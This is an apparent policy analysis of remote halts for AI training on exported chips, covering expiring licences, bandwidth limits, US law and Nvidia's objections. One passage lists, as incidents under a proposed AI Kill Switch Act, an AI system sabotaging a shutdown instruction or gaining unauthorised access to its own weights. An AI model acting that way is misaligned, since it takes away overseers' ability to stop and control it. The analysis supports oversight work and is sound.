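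A location check can work like a licence. If a chip stops or slows down whenever it can't verify its location, whoever runs the landmark servers could disable a particular chip by not answering it, as Petrie and his co-authors note. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would disable a chip if its licence expired or someone moved it without permission. It presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and doesn't claim perfect security.

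### How quickly a halt would take hold

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each licence lasts for 30 days of continuous use, and the renewal dates fall evenly across the month, so that about 3,333 chips renew each day. On day 0, the regulator stops renewing. The chips whose licences were about to run out stop first, while those that renewed the day before last for almost the whole month. Half are still running on day 15, and none on day 30. For N chips with licences of L days, the number still running on day t is:

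N × (1 − t / L)

If licences last L days, the chips do L / 2 full-cluster days of work before the last one stops, where a full-cluster day is one day's work by all 100,000 chips. With 30-day licences, the owner gets 15 full-cluster days. The chips do three quarters of that work in the first 15 days, while most of them are still running.

If the training software could use whatever chips remained, a run with ten days of work left on day 0 would finish in just under 13 days, and the halt would fail. A run with 60 days of work left would complete only a quarter of it.

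The result depends heavily on how the regulator issues the licences:

| Licences | First chips stop | Last chips stop | Full-cluster days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, renewals spread evenly | At once | Day 7 | 3.5 |
| 30 days, renewals spread evenly | At once | Day 30 | 15 |
| 90 days, renewals spread evenly | At once | Day 90 | 45 |
| 30 days, single renewal date, order comes just after it | Day 30 | Day 30 | 30 |
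| 30 days, single renewal date, order comes one day before it | Day 1 | Day 1 | 1 |
| 30 days, spread evenly, two more licences already issued for each chip | Day 60 | Day 90 | 75 |

With a single renewal date, the amount of computing the owner can still do depends on when the order comes. Averaged over all possible order dates, the owner still gets 15 full-cluster days, but the actual number could be anything from zero to 30. That might suit a government that could choose when to give the order, but it would work badly in an emergency, such as a developer losing control of a model the day after the renewal.

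Licences issued in advance weaken remote disablement the most. If each chip has two spare licences, a regulator's decision to stop issuing new ones has no effect for 60 days, which is half of a four-month training run. A regulator that issued spares to reduce its customers' paperwork could easily lose most of its power to halt training.

All these figures assume that work slows in proportion to the number of chips lost, which is optimistic for the owner. In the main example, a licence runs out every 26 seconds, so a run that needed every chip would stop almost immediately. Operators normally keep some machines in reserve, but a reserve of 5,000 chips would last only a day and a half. After that, the engineers would have to reorganise the run for a smaller cluster, and do it again as more chips stopped. They would know the expiry dates, so they could remove each day's expiring chips together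 and restart from a checkpoint.

The loss of computing power also depends on how the chips are grouped. AI servers often hold eight chips that work closely together. Suppose the software can use a server only if all eight are running, and the regulator has scattered the expiry dates at random over 30 days. The chance that all eight chips in a given server are still running on day 5 is (25/30)^8, or about 23 percent, although 83 percent of all chips still have valid licences. Over the month, complete servers would supply only 3.3 full-cluster days instead of 15. The owner could recover some of this loss by moving chips between servers or adapting the software to run on incomplete ones, but either would take time.

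If the allowance falls only while a chip is working, the owner could run the chips in turns. The same 15 full-cluster days would then keep 50,000 chips, half the cluster, running for the entire month, provided the idle ones stayed powered on. A steady cluster of that size is much easier to train on than one that loses thousands of chips a day.

### Stopping lawful users by accident

A chip whose renewal doesn't arrive will stop whether the regulator refused it, a cable broke or an official lost the paperwork. If the chips in the example were renewed only at the last moment, another 3,333 of them would stop each day the issuing service was down.

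Renewing licences early would protect against outages but weaken a halt. If each chip received its next 30-day licence when the current one had ten days left, an outage of up to ten days would stop no chips. But every chip would also have at least ten days left when a halt began, and the owner's remaining computing would rise from 15 full-cluster days to 25. Each extra day of protection against outages gives the owner another full-cluster day after a halt begins. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup when the network fails.

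Power cuts are harder to deal with. In his 2025 design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits that each need their own licence, and every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. Even with only 1,000 circuits per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips that lost electricity for a minute would need 100 million new licences before it could fully resume. If the same event cut the network, the chips would stay disabled until somebody restored a connection or delivered the licences by hand. This is a realistic risk in Abu Dhabi, where the authorities are already planning for Iranian missile attacks.

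Some failures are much rarer but could be far worse. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuing key, every chip that depended on it would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. A flaw in the licence circuits could also disable chips with valid licences. He considers this risk manageable because chipmakers already test many other circuits that a chip depends on.

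A regulator that feared such accidents would probably choose long licences, early renewal and a few spares. These choices are reasonable for a system that runs for years without a halt order, but they also leave the owner with the most computing once a halt is ordered.

### Slowing the chips instead

When its licence expires, a chip could fall back to a reduced mode that is still useful for ordinary work but bad for training a large model, instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues compare this fallback to a bill of rights for chip owners. The reduced mode could permit small clusters, or programs that the authorities had approved in advance, such as a finished model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could then keep serving customers from Abu Dhabi while training of its next model stopped, and a bank whose licence renewal got lost could carry on with most of its work.

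Limiting the connections between chips is the most natural way to do this, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes encrypting the links between chips so that only approved groups can communicate. This would let a regulator cap the number of chips in a cluster. RAND's report includes a similar idea called "fixed set". Such a cap also requires limiting the bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) between each group and the outside. Otherwise the owner could join many small clusters into a large one.

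A bandwidth limit can slow a training run sharply without stopping it. Suppose the chips calculate for ten seconds, exchange results for one second, and repeat. If the limit cuts bandwidth to a hundredth of its normal level, the exchange takes 100 seconds and each step takes 110 seconds instead of 11. A run with one month left would then need ten months.

The owner could respond by exchanging results less often. If the chips exchanged results once every 100 steps, those steps would take 1,000 seconds of calculation and 100 seconds of exchange, as long as before the limit. Developers use methods of this kind to train across distant sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distributed training among the main threats to controls based on computing power. However, when groups of chips rarely exchange results, those results diverge, and the model may learn less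 from each step.

Chips that hold different parts of the same model have to exchange data within every training step, and these exchanges can't be delayed. A bandwidth limit strict enough to affect them would do much more harm to a training run, but it would also hurt customers who only run large finished models. A bandwidth limit is therefore less drastic than an off-switch, and for the same reason it is easier to work around.

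### What needs new silicon

The firmware licence would probably be the quickest of these proposals to deploy, because it could be added to chips already in data centres without new parts. It needs secure boot, rollback protection and a little memory that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two, and Petrie infers the third because rollback protection depends on it. He couldn't tell how much of that memory is free, and thought it might be only tens or hundreds of bits, which could limit how many licences a chip can record. If it had room for 60, each would have to last a month to cover five years of use, and shorter licences would require the alternative design in which the chip makes a new request each time.

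In April 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could be using it within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its products in 2021, because licensing doesn't require telling one kind of work from another. More than two years later, Nvidia hasn't released such firmware. His estimate of the engineering time may still be right, since he assumed a willing chipmaker.

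CNAS also suggested sending early firmware versions to exported chips, particularly in places with a high risk of diversion. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough to withstand users trying to defeat it. Representative Bill Foster plans to require by law that unlicensed chips be stopped from starting up, which Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described as technically harder than verifying chips' location.

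RAND proposed building on counters that H100s already contain, which track calculations, data traffic and power use. Chipmakers would need to add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and anyone can reach them through the firmware.

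Chipmakers would have to design Petrie's embedded off-switches into new chips, because the switches could not be added to chips that had already left the factory. He would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would check for a licence and control some essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. If an owner disabled one block, the others would still stop the chip, so the owner would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would take up little of the chip's area. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

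Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside the same sealed enclosure, to monitor the data going in and out and enforce whatever rules the authorities had agreed. That processor could also require new firmware every three months or so, and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways to build this. Designing it into the chip would be the most secure. Adding it to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the card that connects each machine to the network, would be faster but easier for an attacker to undo.

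By one estimate, it would take one to four years to add the built-in version to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If Nvidia began at the start of 2027, most frontier training would move to chips with the mechanism between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. Slower growth would keep older chips useful for longer.

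Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms classes on-chip metering, which the licences depend on, as still needing research and development. It cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist and an estimate that widespread deployment would take four years after development was finished.

New silicon would therefore come too late for the first buildings of Stargate UAE, whose operators expected capacity this year. A firmware licence could be ready for later phases if Nvidia started soon. Nvidia could load it in the factory, with the rollback counter already set. On chips already delivered, the owner would have to install it, and would be unlikely to agree after receiving a halt order. Washington would therefore need to get the licence onto the chips while relations were good.

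### Refusing updates, repairs and spare parts

The United States could put pressure on the cluster's owner without any new mechanism. It could tell Nvidia and the server makers to stop supporting the cluster, which would cut off software updates, repairs and replacement parts. The chips would keep running, but the owner could no longer replace the ones that failed.

Failure rates give a rough idea of how slowly this would work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of Meta's training on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year. That estimate is probably too high, because engineers can fix many faults by restarting the machine.

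Even at that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose only about 3,000 in a four-month training run. In the licence example, more chips than that stop on the first day. Half the cluster would take about seven years to fail. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, newer chips would have made the cluster useless for frontier training long before then. The owner could slow the decline by storing spares or taking parts from broken machines.

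Losing software updates would matter even less at first, because the installed software would keep working. Security flaws would go unrepaired, but a cluster cut off from the internet is less exposed to them. The owner might eventually struggle to use new training methods that relied on newer software, but this would affect the next training run more than the current one.

Support matters more when a machine needs constant attention. ASML's most advanced machines require regular servicing by the company's own specialists, so losing that support would disrupt a chip factory much sooner than losing suppliers' support would disrupt a data centre. A cluster still under construction would also be more vulnerable than a finished one, since its owner would need the suppliers' engineers to get it working.

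Washington and Nvidia could also use support earlier, to get customers to install licence firmware on chips they already have. Petrie suggests requiring the update for customers to keep a chip's warranty and the favourable treatment that BIS gives some buyers when they apply for more chips.

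## What US law requires and what it leaves out

Chipmakers are unlikely to add an expiring licence to exported chips unless the government requires it, and the government would need legal authority both to require the licence and to withhold renewals. The closest bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers have been rewriting since May 2025 and now seem likely to pass. It would require exporters to show that their chips haven't ended up in China or another forbidden destination, but it wouldn't require anyone to make chips that the government can switch off.

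### The Chip Security Act, draft by draft

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the first versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as S. 1705 and H.R. 3447. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to make exporters fit advanced AI chips with some form of location verification. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a second stage, in which Commerce and the Defense Department would study stronger mechanisms, including workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing). The sponsors hoped that better tracking would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries, according to Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

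The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute draft from July, gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and listed several methods that exporters could use. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, kept those changes in a discussion draft for that year's defence bill. That draft was visibly unfinished, with a report on further mechanisms due a year before the study it was to be based on, and a bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

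The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga credited the Trump administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Three months later he offered a longer text as an amendment to the House defence bill for fiscal year 2027. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), has the most detailed timetable of any of these versions, with a report to Congress after 210 days, a proposed rule after 270 and a final rule within a year.

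| Text | Chips covered | Methods accepted | Main deadline | Reports to Commerce | Further mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | Location verification by any feasible technique | 180 days | Licence holders report diversion, a wrong location or tampering | Study within 1 year, then up to 2 years to require suitable ones |
| July and August 2025 drafts | The same, if marketed for AI data centres | Site audits, company certifications, pings, or another way to verify location | 1 year | The same | Study within 2 years, then up to 2 years to require suitable ones |
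| March 2026 committee version | Advanced AI chips | Site audits, attestations, pings or others, as Commerce decides | 1 year | Commerce must require reports of failed checks and tampering | Study within 2 years, then Commerce may require them within 2 more |
| June 2026 amendment | Data-centre AI chips, but not ordinary processors or network switches | The same | 1 year | Commerce may require such reports | The same, with the study repeated each year for three years |

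The purpose of verification changed along with the deadlines. The 2025 texts required exporters to verify where a chip was, while the 2026 texts require them to verify that nobody has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". The June amendment defines this as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. An exporter could meet the 2026 requirement without knowing which city a chip is in.

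Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's version with the May 2025 bill and notes that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". If owners know when the inspectors are coming, they can move incriminating equipment out first. Rehman has no legal training and presents the post as a quick reading, but the passages it quotes support both points.

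The June amendment gives Commerce considerable power to collect information. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary details from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or exporting it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) treats a similar duty in the committee's version as a new federal mandate on companies that need no export licence, though the office expects them to already have the information. Keeping the record is optional, but Rehman would make it compulsory, partly because a future treaty on AI might need one. The record would also help officials carry out a halt order, because it would list the chips at a site and the companies using them.

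Washington might learn little more about Stargate UAE from the Act. The June amendment lets an American company, or its subsidiary, attest periodically that it can account for all its chips, if it continuously controls their operation, repair and disposal. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the site, so they might qualify, and nobody would need to ping the chips. The Act also requires a security mechanism only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred. If the Act became law in December 2026 and Commerce took the full year allowed, chips delivered before December 2027 would not need a mechanism unless they later moved or changed hands. Commerce could still check the ownership and location of those chips under its separate enforcement powers.

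The amendment would also let Commerce waive any of the requirements. To do so, Commerce would have to consult three other departments and find that the requirements put too great a burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

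The Act has moved towards law as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026) reported in July that Senate leaders would add it to their version, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one text.

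Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had to approve, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the defence bill, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. Her sources said that the three bills had changed minimally and that the combined text could appear within days. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed it. The Act's chances are good because defence bills have passed every year for half a century, but last year Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

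### What the drafts contain about kill switches

The July 2025 draft hints at remote disablement in one place, where it lists "methods to modify the functionality" of chips "that have been illicitly acquired" among the topics for the study of further mechanisms. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing it down or stopping it. The draft is a marked-up copy in which old and new wording run together, so the phrase is probably left over from the May bill, as workload verification seems to be. Neither topic is in the August 2025 text or the June 2026 amendment. Even if it had been kept, the phrase would only have led to a study limited to smuggled chips.

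All three of those texts also contain a clause limiting what the Act directs Commerce to require. In the June amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause appears in texts from before and after the committee's vote in March 2026, so the version the committee approved probably had it too.

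The clause means that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to require one. The June amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. If Commerce already has the authority to require a kill switch, it would keep that authority after the Act passed. The clause would still help a company that challenged such a requirement, because the company could argue that Congress had considered kill switches and chosen not to require them.

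The June amendment leaves a little room for something like an expiring licence. The later studies it requires must cover any method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which would include such a licence. Commerce would then have to weigh the effect on performance and the risk of new security weaknesses. But the same studies must also cover ways to prevent tampering with or "disabling" chips. The drafters were evidently thinking of smugglers and saboteurs rather than a government that wanted to stop a lawful owner's training run.

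### The November 2026 export rule

While Congress negotiated, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page interim rule under its existing powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the rule to 16 November. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, explained it in an interview with ChinaTalk.

Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence to buy advanced AI chips. McGuire said the four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of these chips relative to the size of their economies, as demand that used to go directly to China shifted to them. Brazil was probably included because companies including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, were setting up large data centres there. McGuire expected smugglers to respond by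 moving to countries outside the rule.

The rule also limits how much computing power the owner of a large stock of chips can rent to Chinese companies without a licence, to the equivalent of roughly 200 of the most advanced Blackwell chips, or about 800 H100s. Stargate UAE is supposed to reach the equivalent of two million H100s, so its owner could rent only 0.04 percent of the site to Chinese customers without a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply two fifths of China's AI computing power. McGuire's main complaint was that the limit doesn't apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent machines in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

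The country requirement applies to purchases, so it doesn't affect chips already in a data centre, whereas the rental limit covers how owners use their machines, including those bought years ago. Commerce has also treated part of the rental limit as if it had always existed. In McGuire's account, a company that provided at least half of its computing power to Chinese customers was already breaking the rules. He thought Commerce could use this interpretation against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of supplying chips to China, if officials were willing to enforce it.

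When a company in one of the five countries applies for chips, BIS can also approve the purchase on the condition that the buyer reports its customers or admits inspectors, and the condition continues to apply after delivery. An owner who breaks a condition or exceeds the rental limit risks fines, prosecution and the loss of future supplies, but neither the rules nor the penalties interrupt a computation. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence to send them American technology, but any chips already in their buildings could keep running.

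In his account of the rule, McGuire mentions no requirement to build chips that can be disabled remotely. The rule's rental limit would not apply to the training run in the Abu Dhabi example, because the customer is American. The rule matters to that example mostly as evidence that Commerce believes it can regulate the use of exported chips as well as their shipment.

### Whether Washington could order a company to disable chips

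The chip bills leave open whether the US government could lawfully make Nvidia stop G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, even if Nvidia were able to do so by sending a stop command or withholding licence renewals.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the only bill now before Congress that deals directly with shutdown orders. The government would first have to find that an incident had occurred. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, qualifying incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the operator to limit the model's computing power or shut it down, but would get no direct access to the operator's servers.

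The bill's definitions would probably exclude the training run in Abu Dhabi. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that offers a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, and a model still in training has earned nothing. The definition of an incident also excludes structured testing, where the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

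Of the older and broader laws, the main one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department control over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Commerce decides license applications case by case, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that applications to export advanced AI chips have no presumption of approval. Commerce can therefore attach conditions that a buyer would otherwise refuse. The statute also exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, so an exporter would have few ways to fight a condition.

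The strongest legal basis for a halt is therefore a licence condition written before delivery. A licence for chips going to Abu Dhabi could require the owner to stop training within a day of receiving a notice from BIS, to install firmware that needs regular renewal, and to accept that the renewals might stop. An owner that then defied a halt order would be breaking terms it had accepted in exchange for the chips. The law keeps licensing information confidential, so outsiders cannot readily check whether any Emirati licence has terms like these.

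Without such a condition, revoking the export licence would do much less. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence at short notice, which stops shipments that haven't yet left. But revocation doesn't undo the lawful export of chips that have already arrived, so on an ordinary reading, G42 could go on using them. Revocation also wouldn't affect the chips themselves, because an export licence is a legal permission, separate from the signed files that a chip would check under an expiring-licence scheme.

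US export regulations forbid people to use, service, store or sell an item when they know that its export involved a violation. Running or repairing a smuggled chip can therefore be an offence in itself, which would help against smugglers. In the Abu Dhabi example, however, the owner would commit a violation only by disobeying an order to stop, and only if the original licence included a duty to stop.

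Controls on transfers give the US government some influence over the machines after export. G42 would need permission to re-export them to another country. Within the Emirates, the law treats a change in the user or the use as a transfer, so handing the cluster to a different developer could also require a licence. Spreading the same machines across several sites for the same user, or continuing the same training run, probably would not.

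The US government can also restrict servicing, and Congress is about to do so for chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, one of the other bills in the defence package, would make companies such as ASML get US permission before maintaining restricted machines their customers already own. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have banned such maintenance outright. A similar rule for AI servers would give Commerce clear power to cut off repairs, but that would reduce a cluster's capacity far too slowly to stop a particular training run. Similarly, BIS warned in March 2022 that refuelling or repairing about 100 named planes that had flown to Russia could violate US export law, but Russian airlines continued to fly Western-built jets inside the country.

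These powers all let the government forbid something or set terms for it in advance. They suit an expiring licence much better than a stop command. If the chips need a new signed file every 30 days to keep working, the government can refuse to sign it or forbid Nvidia to send it, which resembles an ordinary export denial. To use a stop command, the government would have to make Nvidia do something to another company's property, which export law supports much less.

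The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 comes closer to letting a president halt training abroad. Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act allows the president to block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents use it for most economic sanctions. It covers people and companies under US jurisdiction, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, even when the property is overseas. A president could use it to forbid all three to work with the site in Abu Dhabi, in an order much like existing sanctions. If OpenAI obeyed, the training run would probably end without any change to the chips.

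The president's authority to also order Nvidia to disable the chips is much less certain. The 1977 statute lets the president "direct and compel" as well as prohibit, and it mentions the use of property, so government lawyers would have a textual argument. But presidents have mostly used the law to freeze assets and stop transactions. A court might want clearer words from Congress before letting the government switch off billions of dollars' worth of equipment owned by a company in a friendly country. Nvidia or G42 could also dispute the emergency itself. If the danger came from a model that an American company was training, they could argue that its source was mostly inside the United States.

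An order would also be of little use if Nvidia couldn't carry it out. Nvidia would currently have to write new firmware and persuade the owner to install it. Legal power to make a company use an existing capability doesn't obviously extend to making it develop a new one.

Sales contracts could remove some of this uncertainty by allowing the supplier to disable the chips on receiving a valid US order. Nvidia often sells through computer makers rather than directly to the final owner, so each company in the chain would have to include the clause in its own sales contract. The clause could also go in the terms of Nvidia's software licences and online services, which the data centre's operator has to accept directly.

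A supplier that disabled the chips without the owner's consent could face claims for breach of contract or for damage to the owner's business. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, also makes it a crime to send a command that deliberately damages a computer without authorisation, and it covers many computers abroad. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it isn't clear that a company acting on a Commerce Department order would qualify. A contract clause allowing remote disablement would be much safer for the supplier in American courts, though an Emirati court could rule differently.

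Leasing the chips would be simpler still. If an American company kept ownership and rented them to the operator in Abu Dhabi, it could end the lease under agreed conditions and switch off its own equipment. The host state could still seize the building, but G42 could no longer argue that Washington had disabled its property. The lease, like a licence condition, would have to be in place before delivery, and a buyer spending $30 billion on a cluster would probably demand a lower price in return.

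### Foster's plan for a licence to run

Representative Bill Foster has proposed something closer to a power to halt training. His first plan, which he described to Reuters in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking chips. Commerce would also write rules to prevent chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster, who has designed computer chips, said it was time to begin discussing with chipmakers how they would build the start-up block.

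The Chip Security Act took up the tracking. Foster says he plans to return to the other half next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to run. He may get a hearing more easily than he did in 2025, because his fellow Democrats will control both chambers from January and, according to Lau and colleagues, have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip exports. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act would not block his bill, since a later Congress can require what the Act left out.

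Such a law could settle the question of authority for new chips by making the technical licence a condition of export everywhere. How much it would help with a halt depends on when the government could refuse a renewal. Foster's 2025 idea was aimed at smuggling, so a chip would fail to start if it had no valid export licence. Every chip in the Abu Dhabi example has one, so it would start. To stop that run, Congress would also have to let the government withdraw permission from an owner who had bought the chips lawfully and kept them where they were supposed to be. Congress would then have to decide what kind of danger would justify the withdrawal.

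## Nvidia's case against kill switches, and the replies

Nvidia would have to build the start-up check that Foster wants, and it has publicly opposed anything of the kind. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out its objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its chips. Reber doesn't discuss halting a training run, but most of his argument would apply to a mechanism that could do it.

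### Reber's argument

Reber argues that a fault that stopped Nvidia's GPUs could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI training, because the chips also run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He also argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure, whereas security engineers prefer several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. He expects attackers to find and use the kill switch, and customers to trust American technology less if they know that somebody else can turn off their machines.

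The first premise is broader than the proposals it answers. Reber's list of uses also includes casino machines and game consoles, which nobody is trying to halt, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covers only data-centre AI chips. A scheme with the same limit would not require a licence for a scanner with its own GPU. But a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service for analysis depends on a data centre, so a narrower version of the premise still holds.

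Reber compares kill switches to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that companies and governments hurried to fix. Those flaws were accidents and useful only to attackers. A licence check would have a legitimate purpose, so its benefits have to be weighed against its dangers. Reber doesn't weigh them, because he assumes every such control is a flaw.

Reber also distinguishes hardware from software. Supporters of kill switches often point out that owners can remotely locate or erase a stolen phone. He replies that these are optional software features under the user's control, and that Nvidia supplies similar software for diagnostics and monitoring with its customers' knowledge and consent. A switch built into the chip would be permanent, and he likens it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

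This conflates whether the control is hidden with whether the owner can remove it. A backdoor is hidden by definition, but a seller could describe an expiring licence in the sales contract and still make it impossible to remove. A halt would require that, because an owner who could remove the licence check would do so when the order came. Reber's main complaint, that the control is beyond the user's reach, is therefore about something a halt requires. Some American lenders already fit cars with devices that prevent the engine from starting when a borrower misses payments. Borrowers accept them because they might not get the loan otherwise, and a chip buyer might accept a licence check for similar reasons.

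### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but left police a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone sent a data block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the field to get the temporary key, and use that to decrypt the conversation.

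The receiving chip checked the field before decrypting anything, to stop people from leaving it out. The check relied on a 16-bit checksum, a number with only 65,536 possible values that is calculated from the rest of the data. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. The two phones would then have a securely encrypted conversation, and the field would be useless to the police.

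Reber writes that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, describes Blaze's discovery as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. But Blaze's attack let users escape surveillance and didn't let strangers listen to their calls. The equivalent for AI chips would be an owner who bypasses the licence check and keeps training, which would undermine the halt but wouldn't endanger hospitals. Clipper is therefore weaker evidence for Reber's third premise than he suggests, though it is quite good evidence that owners can get around a mandatory control.

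It does support his premise about trust. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support for it disappeared.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It points out that Clipper required new hardware, exposed what people said and used secret algorithms, while a timing check needs only a software update and reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing. These differences are real, but only some apply to an expiring licence. Such a licence wouldn't expose anyone's data, and its design could be public, but it would need a check that the owner can't remove and a powerful key held by someone else.

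### Which controls the argument applies to

Reber's premises apply to some controls much more than others. In the table, "disclosed" means the buyer knows about the mechanism before paying for the chip.

| Premise | Voluntary location report | Disclosed mandatory location report | Disclosed expiring licence | Secret backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure could harm vital services | Barely: the chips keep running | Barely, unless a failed check stops the chip | Yes, if those services use licensed chips | Yes |
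| Single point of failure | Only for location data | Only for location data, but for more chips | Yes: the issuing key and the renewal service | Yes |
| Attackers will find and use it | Easy to find, with little to gain | Easy to find, and the data is worth stealing | Easy to find, and worth attacking | Probably, and owners couldn't prepare |
| Trust will suffer | A little | Somewhat | A lot | Most of all, once somebody exposes it |

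The most serious objection to location reports comes from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which points out that the US government and its allies buy the same chips, so hackers who broke into the reporting system might learn where sensitive military or government machines are. A voluntary scheme lets those users stay out.

The Action Fund replies that companies already collect more revealing information, such as power use, which can show when a customer is training a model. It also says that companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion to the government. That fairly described the 2025 drafts, but the June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user, which would be a more valuable target for theft.

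The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also says that the original bill would in effect have put a kill switch in every product. That goes too far, because the bill ordered only a study. The center's warning that attackers could use a location mechanism to disable chips is more plausible. A timing check can't stop a chip, but a program with administrator rights on thousands of machines could do a lot of damage if somebody replaced it with a malicious version.

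Software that customers choose to install carries this risk too. In July 2024 a faulty update to software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Reber's distinction between built-in hardware and chosen software therefore doesn't reliably show which systems can fail all at once, although the owner of a crashed computer could at least remove the program.

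Supporters of the bill also overstate their case. The Action Fund says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from requiring a kill switch. The group has a stronger case when it says that a chip with location software would keep working normally after being moved to another country. It adds that the owner would control the software, which answers much of Reber's argument but also means that a smuggler could turn the software off.

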